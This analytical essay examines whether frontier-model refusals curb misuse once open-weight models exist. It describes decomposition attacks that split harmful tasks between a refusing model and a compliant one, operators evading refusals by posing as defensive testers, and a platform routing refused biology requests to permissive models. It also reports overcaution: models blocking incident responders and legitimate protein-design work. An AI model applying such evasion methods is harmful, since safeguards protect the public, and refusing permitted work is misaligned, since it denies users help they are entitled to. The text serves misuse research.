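If more developers filtered effectively, refusals by frontier models would matter more, because attackers would have a worse substitute. In the invented four-step project from earlier, refusals cut the chance of success by 71 percent. If filtering made the open-weight model useless at the design step, the attacker would have to rely on their own skill there, and the cut would rise to 85 percent. Filtering would have this effect only as new open-weight models became more capable than the unfiltered ones people have already downloaded.

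## Can a weak model that complies draw on a strong one that refuses?

An attacker can use both a frontier model and an open-weight one on the same project. Some steps of a harmful project are hard but look innocent, and the frontier model will usually help with those. Others are openly harmful but fairly easy, and the attacker can take them to the open-weight model. In the invented four-step project, the design questions that passed for ordinary engineering were an innocent-looking step.

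The effect of a refusal then depends on how a step looks as well as how hard it is:

| | An open-weight model can do it | Only the frontier model can do it |
|---|---|---|
| **The step looks harmless** | Both models help | The frontier model helps |
| **The step is openly harmful** | The open-weight model helps | A refusal denies the step |

Refusals deny the attacker something in only one of the four cases. A test that requests the whole project at once can't show which case the hard steps fall into, because the frontier model may refuse the whole project and still help with every part the attacker finds difficult.

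### The 2024 experiment

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) turns this idea into a threat model, a precise description of what an attacker can do and what counts as success. On each turn, the attacker sends a request to one of a set of models and can use everything the models have produced so far. A test checks whether each output is the harmful thing the attacker wants. The attacker wins if an output passes the test within a fixed number of turns.

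Only the final output has to be harmful, so a frontier model can contribute to it without producing anything its developer would want to block. The threat model also has to limit the attacker's abilities, because otherwise someone who could write the harmful output unaided could have any model copy it, and the test would count that as misuse.

Jones and colleagues tested this on programs with a deliberate security flaw. They took 100 programming problems at the level of an advanced university course and chose three possible flaws for each, making 300 tasks. A Claude 3 model wrote the ordinary program, and an open-weight model then added the flaw. GPT-4 judged whether the result worked and contained the flaw.

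Each open-weight model also attempted the tasks alone, once in a single request and once in the same two stages. The two-stage baseline is needed because splitting a task might help even without a second model. The table shows success rates in percent for the open-weight models, with the weakest and the strongest of the three Claude 3 models as partners.

| Open-weight model | Alone, one request | Alone, two stages | With Claude 3 Haiku | With Claude 3 Opus |
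|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 11.0 | 10.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.3 | 4.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.0 | 3.3 | 39.0 | 42.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3 | 17.0 | 42.0 | 49.7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3 | 16.3 | 24.3 | 31.3 |

Opus alone never succeeded, because it nearly always refused. Llama 2 70B alone succeeded about 3 percent of the time at best, but the two together reached 43 percent. This is the largest gain in the table and the one people usually cite. With Opus, Mistral 7B's success rate rose from 24 to 50 percent, but Mixtral's rose only from 25 to 31 percent. If Mixtral's runs with and without Opus were independent, chance would produce a difference that large about one time in ten.

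These figures don't establish that the gain shrinks as the open-weight model improves. Mistral and Mixtral did equally well alone, yet Mistral gained four times as much. Mixtral still had room to improve, since it failed three quarters of the tasks without help. The smaller Llama models gained little because they often couldn't do even their own part of the work. In a second experiment, on 130 malicious scripts, Mixtral gained more than Mistral. With help from Opus, Mixtral went from 14 successes to 28, and Mistral went from three to seven.

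The two right-hand columns are more directly relevant to refusals by the *strongest* model. Paired with Llama 2 70B, Anthropic's smallest model, Haiku, was almost as useful as Opus. If Opus had refused even the ordinary programming, the attacker could have used Haiku instead and lost about four percentage points.

These tasks were also artificial. Claude 3 Opus wrote them, and nobody checked GPT-4's verdicts against those of security professionals. Jones and colleagues thought that having experts label 12,000 outputs would cost too much, and some of them struggled to judge the programs without AI help. But the basic effect doesn't depend on GPT-4 as a judge, because it also appeared in an experiment they graded by hand, without knowing which model had made what. In that experiment, an open-weight image model succeeded in producing sexually explicit pictures of unusual scenes 2 percent of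 the time alone and 30 percent of the time when it altered harmless pictures from DALL-E 3, a closed model.

### Newer models

In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, the closest work to a replication, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) point out that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o did not refuse the sample tasks from the malicious-script experiment. An attacker doesn't need to split up a task that the strong model will do anyway.

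Brown and colleagues therefore looked for questions that were hard for weak models and refused by strong ones. About 1 percent of the candidate questions met both criteria, leaving 50 multiple-choice questions on dangerous biology. GPT-5 answered about 1 percent of these correctly when asked directly, because it refused nearly all of them. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, got about 30 percent right when the questions were divided into parts and it worked through the parts alone, a little better than guessing among four options. When GPT-5 answered the parts, the success rate rose to 45 percent, and a better way of dividing the questions raised it to 51 percent.

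The extra successes came from GPT-5's knowledge, not from the splitting. On ordinary questions that a strong model would answer directly, splitting lowered accuracy.

GPT-5's refusals still had some effect here, since it answered only about half of the harmless-looking parts. A model can refuse such questions too, but then it also refuses students and researchers who ask them for good reasons.

Brown and colleagues repeated the test with larger open-weight models. The table gives the percentage of the biology questions answered correctly. The figure for Kimi K2 alone is calculated from the gain they report.

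| Open-weight model | Alone | With GPT-5 | With Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 34 | 71 | 81 |
| Kimi K2 | 50 | 76 | 83 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68 | 78 | 88 |
| Qwen3-235B | 73 | 73 | 85 |

Here the gain does seem to shrink as the Qwen models get larger. GPT-5 added about 15 points to the smallest Qwen model, 10 to the 72B version and nothing to Qwen3-235B. Llama and Kimi gained much more, but they had refused some of the questions themselves. An attacker could remove their refusal training and would have less to gain from GPT-5.

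Qwen3-235B alone also did much better than the small Qwen model with GPT-5's help. A better open-weight model helped this attacker more than access to one of the strongest closed models did.

The evidence has weak points. The test had only 50 questions, so each gain is uncertain by about five points either way, and the difference between a gain of 10 points and no gain could be partly luck. Brown and colleagues also counted an answer as correct if three strong models agreed on it, and one of the three was a Qwen3 model, which probably inflated Qwen3-235B's solo score. Gemini 2.5 still added 12 points to that score, though Gemini 2.5 Pro refused far less than GPT-5 and got 65 percent right when asked directly. The gains were modest on a smaller set of cybersecurity questions, partly because the closed models refused fewer of them.

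Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, held the weak model fixed and varied the strong one. For 600 harmful goals, four AI models compared the finished answers in pairs and judged which gave more practical help. Within both the Qwen3 and the Gemma 3 families, answers from larger models tended to be more useful to the attacker. GPT-5.2, the newest closed model in the test, remained competitive. It fully refused only 1.8 percent of the harmless-looking questions and partly refused another 19 percent, and partial refusals often left something usable. DeepSeek's model refused 11 percent outright and ranked as less harmful than its ability would suggest. Because the judgments were relative, even the better answer in a pair might not have been good enough to act on.

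*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) found that current AI agents, which are models that act through software tools, refuse a harmful task far more often when given the whole task than when given its parts separately.

No published study appears to have paired one of the best open-weight models of 2026, such as Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3, with the strongest closed models. On any fixed set of tasks, the gain from adding a closed model should disappear once open-weight models can do all of them. But attackers can move on to harder tasks, where the gain may be as large as before. To settle whether pairing still helps attackers, a study would have to use tasks that the best open-weight model still fails on its own.

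### Why a filter can't catch it

A filter on a model's output checks a single answer or conversation. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that no such filter can guarantee safety, because a person who knows how the pieces fit together can build something forbidden from individually permissible answers. Their example is ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Some of its components, such as code for encrypting files, also appear in ordinary programs, so a filter that blocked every component would block much legitimate programming too.

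Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, propose measuring what the attacker learns instead of whether each answer is allowed. Take a dangerous question with one right answer. The attacker believes that answer with probability *p* before consulting the strong model and *q* afterwards. The leakage is

*q × log(q / p)*

Suppose the strong model's help raises the attacker's confidence in the right answer from 0.25 to 0.9. With natural logarithms, the leakage is 1.15. If the attacker's own open-weight model had already raised that confidence to 0.8, the leakage from the same help would be only 0.11. This is marginal risk applied to a set of answers, and it is one reason to expect the strong model to matter less as the weak one improves.

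The 2024 paper also proves that limiting leakage makes a model less useful. One way to enforce a limit is to withhold answers at random. If the most revealing answer would leak 1.0 and the developer allows 0.1, the model can give a real answer only one time in ten. Honest users who ask the same question are refused just as often, because the mechanism does not depend on who is asking. The limit applies to each answer separately, so someone who asks ten questions may learn up to ten times as much.

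The proof covers safeguards that treat everyone alike. A developer that knows who its users are has more options, so the 2023 paper recommends access controls and user monitoring, which are standard in computer security. Brown and colleagues tested user monitoring. They measured how often a detector ranked a randomly chosen harmful case above a harmless one, where guessing gives 50 percent. A standard filter given one question at a time scored 60 percent on the parts of split tasks. A larger model given a user's most suspicious questions together scored 86 percent. However, the larger model produced many false alarms when only a few of a user's questions were harmful, and the method works only if the developer can link a user's sessions to one another.

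Even with perfect monitoring, the closed model's developer would see only part of the project, because the attacker sends the openly harmful requests to an open-weight model on their own machine, which nobody monitors.

### Is harmless-looking help available anyway?

One objection is that if a request looks harmless, many honest people must need the same thing, so textbooks, forums and other models will supply it. Whether the strongest model answers would then make no difference.

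Some of the evidence supports this. Haiku was nearly as good a partner as Opus, and GPT-5 added nothing measurable to Qwen3-235B. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that in August 2025, DeepSeek and Kimi models, like gpt-oss, were already about as good at practical biology as one of OpenAI's frontier models.

Yet a harmless step can still be very hard. Translating a large program into another language is harmless, but GLM-5.2 scored only about half as much as Mythos Preview on this task in CAISI's tests. A closed service can also be more useful than an equally capable open-weight model. Brown and colleagues mention faster hardware, private data and built-in tools, which an attacker might not be able to reproduce.

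Liao and colleagues offer a theorem that helps to separate what is available from what is usable. It compares the chance that answers from a given model add up to something harmful, *R(model)*, with the chance if the answers perfectly matched what the training data supports, *R(data)*:

*|R(model) − R(data)| ≤ √(D / 2)*

*D* is the model's excess loss summed over all the questions, which measures how far its answers depart from that ideal. Better models have a smaller *D*, so their risk must lie closer to the risk already latent in the data. If the data doesn't contain the ingredients for harm, the theorem gives no reason to expect harm from a better model.

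The objection is right that the ingredients already exist somewhere, but a strong model can find them, correct them and put them in usable form, which someone without training may be unable to do alone. The theorem doesn't establish how much that help is worth. With five questions and an excess loss of 0.01 on each answer, the two risks can differ by at most 16 percentage points. But if each answer is 300 tokens long, an excess loss of 0.01 per *token* adds up to 15 over the five questions. The bound is then 2.7, which is uninformative because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

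Liao and colleagues also trained small models on text that contained the facts behind 100 household-style instructions but not the instructions themselves. Larger models predicted the missing instructions better. But the text also contained the supporting facts for the comparison set, so the gap between the two sets can't show that the facts helped.

The objection therefore holds for harmless-looking steps of moderate difficulty, and most harmless-looking steps are probably of this kind. It fails for those at the edge of what any model can do. These do require a frontier model, but refusals don't prevent its use, because the model answers requests that look harmless.

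This helps explain why refusals should matter more for some skills than for others. A request for a working browser exploit is hard to disguise, although a legitimate security tester might make it too. A question about why a cell culture died could come from any biology student. Refusals can keep the exploit out of reach until open-weight models can write one, but they can hardly ever keep the laboratory advice out of reach.

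### When the weak model learns from the strong one

Splitting a task requires the strong model's help each time. Distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, permanently gives the weaker model some of the strong model's ability. If the weaker model has open weights, people can keep using it even if the account that collected the outputs is later banned.

Distillation's contribution to the progress of open-weight models became a political issue in July 2026. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, accused Moonshot AI of building an internal platform for covert, large-scale distillation of American models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions were an option. Both posted their statements on X just after Moonshot had announced Kimi K3.

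Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, replied that distillation could not explain away Kimi K3's performance. His view deserves some weight because OpenAI would benefit from the opposite one. Lambert also thinks people overstate the effect of distillation, and he expects it to decline as training methods change. Uren agrees with them. None of this shows that Kratsios was wrong about what Moonshot did, since a company can copy on a large scale and still owe most of its progress to its own work.

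GLM-5.3 provides some indirect evidence for the doubters. It came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits, but only Anthropic's partners could use that model. Of the public models, GPT-5.5 could barely do this work and Fable 5 had safeguards against it. Unless someone got past those safeguards or leaked a partner's access, Z.ai had few good examples of this skill to copy. Distillation could still have helped by making GLM-5.3 better at programming in general.

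The answer determines how much safeguards on the strongest models can slow the progress of weaker ones. Suppose open-weight developers need six months to match a given closed model, and a third of their speed comes from distillation. Blocking distillation completely would extend that to nine months. If distillation accounts for only a tenth of their speed, blocking it would add about three weeks.

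A delay of this kind would keep refusals effective for longer. In the invented project, refusals lost most of their effect once the open-weight model improved at design. If that improvement came three months later, refusals would keep their earlier effect for three more months.

But refusing dangerous requests does not prevent distillation. A developer could refuse every question about weapons and still have its model distilled through millions of ordinary questions about programming. At most, refusals keep the copying model from getting examples on the dangerous subjects themselves, and even that protection is partial. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) found that an open-weight model trained only on a safeguarded model's harmless answers closed about 40 percent of its gap to an unrestricted frontier model in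 hazardous chemistry.

Blocking distillation directly causes problems of its own. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June with a safeguard that passed suspicious requests to the older Opus 4.8. According to the Stimson Center, the company told users about these switches when the subject was hacking, biology or chemistry, but not when it was distillation. AI researchers objected that Anthropic was misleading its users and hampering open research. Two days after the release, the company apologised and made the switch visible. Distillation is hard to block for much the same reason as split tasks, because a request from someone copying the model can look like one from someone studying it.

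Better defenses against distillation have arrived at about the same time as the American limits on Chinese companies' use of advanced chips abroad. If open-weight models now fall further behind, it will be hard to tell which caused it.

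## After a refusal, who switches to an open-weight model?

In the invented four-step project, an attacker refused by the frontier model always switches to the best tool still available. Real people may instead reword the request, open another account, settle for a worse model or give up. Most public evidence about what people do after a refusal comes from reports by developers of closed models on the misuse they have caught.

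### An espionage campaign that used Claude

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group tried to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded with a few. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work.

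Claude's training to refuse such work did not stop the operators. They claimed to work for security firms and told Claude it was helping with defensive tests. Their software also split the attack into tasks that each looked legitimate. Anthropic noticed them because they kept going for so long, peaking at several requests per second. It then spent ten days tracing the operation, closing accounts as it found them, warning affected organisations and working with the authorities.

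Unlike a refusal, those warnings could help organisations that the group had already attacked. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own computers, no developer could have sent the warnings.

A state-sponsored group could surely have paid for the hardware. Anthropic doesn't report why this one chose Claude, but capability is the most likely reason. AISI estimates that open-weight models were then six to ten months behind on cyber skills, and the group needed a model that could work for hours with little supervision. Even Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained credentials that didn't work. A weaker model would presumably have made more of these mistakes. The group also had little reason to try another model, since Claude did what it asked.

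### Staying after open-weight models improved

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, when open-weight models had become much stronger. Many attackers still used Claude. The company chose these cases because they were notable, so they don't show what typical misuse looks like.

Theft partly explains why some attackers don't switch. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist attacked 42 European political parties, media outlets and think tanks, and broke into at least 14 of them. The campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen API keys, which are codes that let a customer's software use a model at the customer's expense. A stolen key provides free computing, and the activity appears under the name of the key's owner. An open-weight model would also have kept the hacker's name out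 of Anthropic's records, but the hacker would have had to pay to run it.

Demand for Claude is strong enough that criminals sell fake versions of it. One group advertised cheap access to Claude, but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model and stole the customers' Anthropic logins. Some of those customers may have been ordinary people looking for a discount, so this is only weak evidence about what attackers want.

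Several of the weapons cases involved both kinds of tool. A cell in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Claude's safeguards blocked many but not all of the cell's requests, partly because the cell hid its purpose and spread the work over many sessions. When a test firing apparently failed, the cell returned within hours to ask Claude why. Anthropic banned its accounts, but the cell had already built simulation software that worked offline.

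A military researcher in China used Claude to build software for planning attacks on air defences while also running a self-hosted model on an internal network. A consultant used Claude to build a phone-monitoring platform for Mali's state intelligence service, and the finished platform ran on local models. Closing the consultant's account stopped development but didn't affect the platform. Both used Claude for difficult engineering and kept what they built on machines that Anthropic couldn't reach.

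### What people did when Claude refused

Anthropic's biology cases come closest to showing what happens after a refusal. The company does not claim that any of the scientists involved meant harm.

In May 2026 Anthropic's biology filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity better. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to American models from countries where the company doesn't offer service. The platform's developer had set it up to use a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse.

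Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked to the platform, but the operator returned within days. The developer then added a test that failed if a sensitive biology request reached Claude instead of a more permissive model. Claude wrote much of this code because the developer had described the project as a way to reduce excessive refusals.

The scientists did not need to know which models were more permissive, because the platform switched for them. Once one skilled intermediary switches models for all its users, a refusal no longer stops the users who don't know about the alternatives. Anthropic does not identify the competitor's model, so the case does not show whether the platform switched to an open-weight one.

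Another researcher planned experiments on adapting a deadly bird flu virus to mammals. Filters on the stronger Claude models blocked such work, so the researcher exchanged thousands of messages over several weeks with Claude Sonnet 4 and later Haiku 4.5, which belong to Anthropic's weakest class of models. Anthropic judges that these models gave mostly clerical help, much less than its stronger models could have given.

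This is the clearest sign in the report that refusals kept someone from getting something they wanted. By May 2026 the researcher could have used DeepSeek V4-Pro, which had matched Claude Opus 4.5 on AISI's narrow cyber tasks and was probably more capable than Sonnet 4 overall. If the researcher used only Claude, the refusals had more effect than they would have had on someone who always picks the best tool. But Anthropic can't see which other tools the researcher was using.

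Refusals also led some users to switch from one closed model to another. Anthropic reports that Z.ai tried to distil Claude Fable 5's cyber skills before releasing GLM-5.3, but gave up because the model's safeguards interfered. Z.ai then reportedly switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because it judged their safeguards to be weaker. If Anthropic is right, Z.ai had more good examples of cyber work to copy than the limited access to Mythos Preview would suggest, so distillation may have contributed more to GLM-5.3 than skeptics think.

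Bans don't seem to keep determined people out for long, so they do little to limit the number of attempts. The operator of the chikungunya platform took only days to get back in. When Anthropic closed a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that Alibaba was using for distillation, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool.

The total number of bans is a poor measure of their effect. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts from January to June 2026, up from 1.45 million in the previous six months (Anthropic, 2026). These figures cover every kind of violation, including use from an unsupported country, and one organisation can account for thousands of bans.

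### Do serious attackers avoid closed models?

Joshua Saxe, who writes about AI and cybersecurity, argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026) that attackers are unlikely to rely heavily on services where dedicated teams watch and block them. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, he explains that even an attacker who gets past the refusals leaves a record of targets and methods, which defenders may read later. Saxe thinks this risk limited attackers' use of AI agents until June 2026, when GLM-5.2 gave them a model that could do long tasks and that they could run privately on eight Nvidia H200 chips.

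The risk he describes is real. Anthropic worked out from activity on Claude that two members of a Chinese-speaking espionage group were undergraduates at a university in Hunan, and that one of them was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. Attackers also tried hard to hide, using stolen keys, resellers and false identities.

Yet the same group used Claude around the clock to look for unknown flaws in security products. Another group, whose methods fit Russian state espionage, used AI at every stage of its operations, from choosing phishing targets to sorting stolen data. These serious attackers relied heavily on a monitored service, which counts against the idea that monitoring had kept such attackers away before GLM-5.2 came out. But most of the cases Anthropic dates began before that release, so they can't show whether attackers have left since.

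Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research arm, claims that after frontier developers banned state-sponsored hackers, the hackers "simply moved" their research to self-hosted models without restrictions. It names no group and describes no case. None of the operations described above provides first-hand evidence of such a move either. The closest case is the Chinese researcher who self-hosted a model, but the researcher was already running it alongside Claude before the ban.

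We can't conclude much from that lack of evidence, because a closed developer sees only the people who use its service. Suppose a model refuses 1,000 attackers, and 300 keep trying with new accounts, 600 move to private open-weight models and 100 give up. Suppose instead that 300 keep trying, nobody moves and 700 give up. The refusals stopped seven times as many people in the second case, but the developer's records would be the same in both.

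The people it catches are also likely to be less careful than those it misses. GTG-1002 drew attention by running a large operation at high speed, and a quieter group might have gone unnoticed.

Nobody has comparable records for open-weight models that people run privately. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* notes that a search on Hugging Face for "abliterated" models, which have been modified to remove their refusals, returns more than 8,000 results. This shows that such models are easy to find, but not how many people use them for attacks.

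Evidence from attackers' own computers avoids part of the problem. The files that OALABS Research studied show a hacker using closed models, but this is a single case from before GLM-5.2, and the hacker was so careless that researchers obtained his files. A larger collection of such cases would be better evidence than more reports from closed developers.

Victims usually can't fill the gap, because an attack doesn't reveal which model carried it out. Hugging Face learned this in July 2026.

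### How refusals sent defenders to open-weight models

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intrusion by an automated system that ran many AI agents at once. The system got in through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and spread through several internal computer clusters over a weekend. The company could not tell whether the agents ran on a closed model that someone had tricked or on an open-weight one.

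*What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) reports that OpenAI identified the models behind the attack as its own GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model. OpenAI (2026) describes the breach as an incident during a model evaluation. The incident is therefore good evidence of how refusals affect the people responding to an attack, but not of which models criminals prefer.

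The intruder had left a log of more than 17,000 actions, full of real attack commands and exploit code. Hugging Face wanted AI models to help analyse it, but when its security team sent the material to closed models, the providers' filters blocked the requests. Hugging Face writes that the filters "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". It does not name the models, but CBS News and *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identify them as Claude Opus and Fable.

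Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. It found that this also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving its systems. Some companies would choose a private model for that reason alone, so refusals don't explain all of defenders' use of open-weight models. Hugging Face recommends having a capable model ready before an incident, but adds that its experience is not an argument against safeguards on closed models.

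Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Coursera, had a similar experience with less at stake. In *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, Ng (2026) describes how his team asked AI agents to look for security flaws in OpenWorker, its own open-source program. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, mapped possible lines of attack, then refused to go further. Claude Code, running Fable 5, tried to hand the job to a less capable model. The team finished the review with GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

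Ng doesn't report what the open-weight models found, or whether the less capable Claude model would have been good enough. If that model was Opus 4.8, Fable 5's original fallback, it had beaten GLM-5.2 on both of CAISI's hacking tests. So the switch may have restored the team's control over the work without giving it a better reviewer.

Most organisations would find it harder to switch than Hugging Face, whose business, Cisco Talos points out, is hosting open-weight models. Buying suitable chips can take months, and most security teams have nobody who knows how to run a large model. Among other options, Talos proposes a gateway that detects refusals and sends those requests to a private model with fewer restrictions. The chikungunya platform's developer had built much the same thing to get round Claude's biology filter.

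Cisco Talos also writes that refusals burden defenders but not attackers. Anthropic's cases contradict this, since attackers spent effort on stolen keys, false identities and disguised requests, and the bird flu researcher ended up with weak models. But an honest defender in a hurry can't use most of those methods, so a filter that treats both alike may well hinder the defender more.

### The same biology questions, very different refusal rates

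In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) measured how often models refuse legitimate scientific work. They wrote 47 protein-design tasks, each in three versions with nearly the same wording but different targets. The first version targeted a harmless human protein, the second a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and the third a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly controlled organisms. In May 2026, they gave each of 19 models all 141 requests five times, and three other AI models classified the answers.

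Refusal rates across models ranged from 0.1 to 94.6 percent in the paper's abstract and from 0.6 to 94.9 percent in its results section, perhaps because the paper defines a refusal in two slightly different ways. Depending on the model, a biologist could get help with anywhere from almost none to nearly all of their requests.

Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, refused most often, but DeepSeek V3.2, which also has open weights, was among the models that refused least. A scientist looking for an open-weight alternative therefore has to choose with some care or remove the model's refusals.

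Weidener and colleagues also wrote 15 requests that any model should refuse, each openly asking for help making something more harmful. The table shows how often some of the models refused them.

| Model | Weights | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | closed | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | closed | 100% |
| Kimi K2.6 | open | 100% |
| GLM-5 | open | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 | open | 14.7% |
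| GPT-5.4 Mini | closed | 10.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | open | 1.3% |

So someone with bad intentions could have switched from GPT-5.5 to a smaller model from the same company. The smaller model might have given worse answers, but Weidener and colleagues did not test this.

A high refusal rate doesn't necessarily make a model safer. Weidener and colleagues also calculated how much more often each model refused the most sensitive version of a task than the harmless one. Grok 4.20 had the largest difference, at 79 percentage points, but ranked only seventh for refusals overall. For Claude Opus 4.7, the difference was 65 percent smaller than for earlier versions, and the model was no better at picking out sensitive requests.

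This measure is also flawed because it rewards models for refusing sensitive requests that have a legitimate purpose. One such request is for a protein that binds tightly to a bacterial toxin and might therefore serve as an antidote. The authors also work for a company, Applied Scientific Intelligence, and are mainly concerned with refusals that interrupt automated research. If a model refused one step in ten at random, only 35 percent of ten-step projects would run without interruption.

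### Can checking users solve this?

The usual reply is gated access, which would let a developer relax its filter for an incident responder it has already checked. *RefusalBench* suggests that this is technically possible, at least for Anthropic. In 99.8 percent of refusals by Claude models, the judges recorded a safety policy as the reason. Weidener and colleagues think this points to something in Anthropic's service, not in the models themselves. A developer can switch off a filter in its service for a checked customer without retraining the model.

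Anthropic reached a similar conclusion from its own cases, and now thinks that trusted-user programmes are the only safe way to offer its most advanced biology capabilities. Two researchers used Claude to redesign toxins and venoms. Claude's biology filter mostly didn't block them, because it is meant to keep novices away from known weapons. The same work could lead to a painkiller or a poison. Under a trusted-user programme, Anthropic would check users' accounts and institutions, and keep enough data to notice misuse.

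Narrower refusals are another option, since they spare honest users from having to prove who they are. Claude Opus 5 drafted a full grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The filter allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. Many legitimate virologists would welcome that kind of help. But this user reached Claude through a covert reseller with more than a dozen customers. Anthropic also notes that the same knowledge would help someone who wanted to preserve or strengthen the virus's defences against the immune system.

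When only selected partners can use a model, attackers may also try to steal their access. A Russian-speaking group attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model through one of them. The group never reached the model, but each partner with special access gives such groups another target.

Some honest users would still be left out. Partner programmes such as Project Glasswing suit large, well-known organisations better than a volunteer who maintains a small open-source project or an independent researcher with no institution to vouch for them. A company under attack can't wait for a developer to check its identity, so it would have to apply before an attack. Companies that can't let outsiders store their sensitive data couldn't accept the monitoring.

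Scientists in countries where the developer offers no service could not apply. Anthropic searched a month of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. An open-weight model may be the best model many of these researchers can use without breaking a provider's rules.

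## What does a delay of a few months buy?

If every attacker whom the strongest model refuses switches to an open-weight model as soon as one is good enough, safeguards only delay when attackers get a new ability. The delay can still prevent a good deal of harm if defenders use it to fix the weaknesses that the ability would expose. In cybersecurity, AISI estimated that open-weight models trail the strongest models by four to seven months.

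### The arithmetic of a head start

The benefit depends on how fast defenders work. Suppose a new model can break into a certain set of systems, and defenders with early access start fixing them at once. If the unfixed share halves every *T* months, the share still exposed after a delay of *d* months is

*2^(−d / T)*

The table applies the formula to three invented rates.

| Length of delay | Halves every 2 months | Halves every 12 months | Halves every 5 years |
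|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 85% | 97% | 99% |
| 90 days | 36% | 84% | 97% |
| 4.7 months | 20% | 76% | 95% |
| 12 months | 2% | 50% | 87% |

In 2026, defenders had roughly 4.7 months between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of an open-weight model that nearly matched it on some exploit tests. Defenders who halve their number of vulnerable systems every two months would have fixed four in five of them in that time, while those who need a year to halve it would have fixed about one in four.

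A company that can send an update to all its users automatically might achieve the two-month rate, but many systems take much longer. The blogger jyn points out that critical systems often need a technician on site, or a slow staged update to avoid an outage, and that a patched Linux kernel does not protect a power grid running Windows Server 2012. If 30 percent of systems are never updated and the rest follow the two-month rate, 44 percent remain exposed after 4.7 months, and no delay would bring the figure below 30 percent.

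Biological defences take far longer to build. Vaccines need development, trials and factories, and can't be distributed overnight like a software update. The five-year halving time is a guess, but it fits Amodei's worry that the defence would take years. At that rate, a delay of 4.7 months leaves 95 percent of the original vulnerability. Halving it would take a five-year lag, many times longer than any measured so far.

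In biology, then, a short delay mainly keeps the ability from attackers for a few more months. If the ability adds a 2 percent chance of catastrophe per year, a 4.7-month delay avoids about 0.8 percentage points of risk. That reduction is worth having, but the world is hardly any safer once the delay ends.

Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that society can wait and see how much damage criminals do with open-weight hacking models. The damage might cost billions of dollars, but people would notice it. The essay contrasts this with a takeover by a superintelligent AI, which would avoid alerting anyone until it was ready. An engineered pandemic falls between the two because people would notice it, but possibly too late to contain it.

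A constant lag also helps defenders repeatedly, because every new level of ability reaches attackers late. Suppose closed models reach a new level every four months, each level exposes 1,000 more flaws, and open-weight models always follow 4.7 months behind. In the long run, if defenders work at the two-month rate, attackers who reach a new level find about 260 unfixed flaws, compared with about 1,330 if they got each level at the same time as defenders. At the twelve-month rate, the figures are about 3,700 and 4,850, so slow defenders still benefit from the lag but face a large backlog either way.

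Whether defenders can ever catch up depends on how many flaws there are. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, described two possibilities in Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. Either there is "a huge but finite pool of flaws", which people can find and fix, or every new model will reveal kinds of flaw that nobody had imagined. In April, Stamos expected open-weight models to take about six months to catch up with the strongest models at finding bugs.

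### What defenders fixed before GLM-5.3

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. On 14 August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. Selected security partners got access during the delay. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai then published the weights, which puts the release at about 28 August, 143 days after the Glasswing announcement. In September, Fasano and colleagues wrote that models with abilities similar to those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived".

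Z.ai's two-week delay was too short to achieve much. Even at the two-month rate, 85 percent of systems would still be exposed when it ended. Z.ai also said its models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, and offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers.

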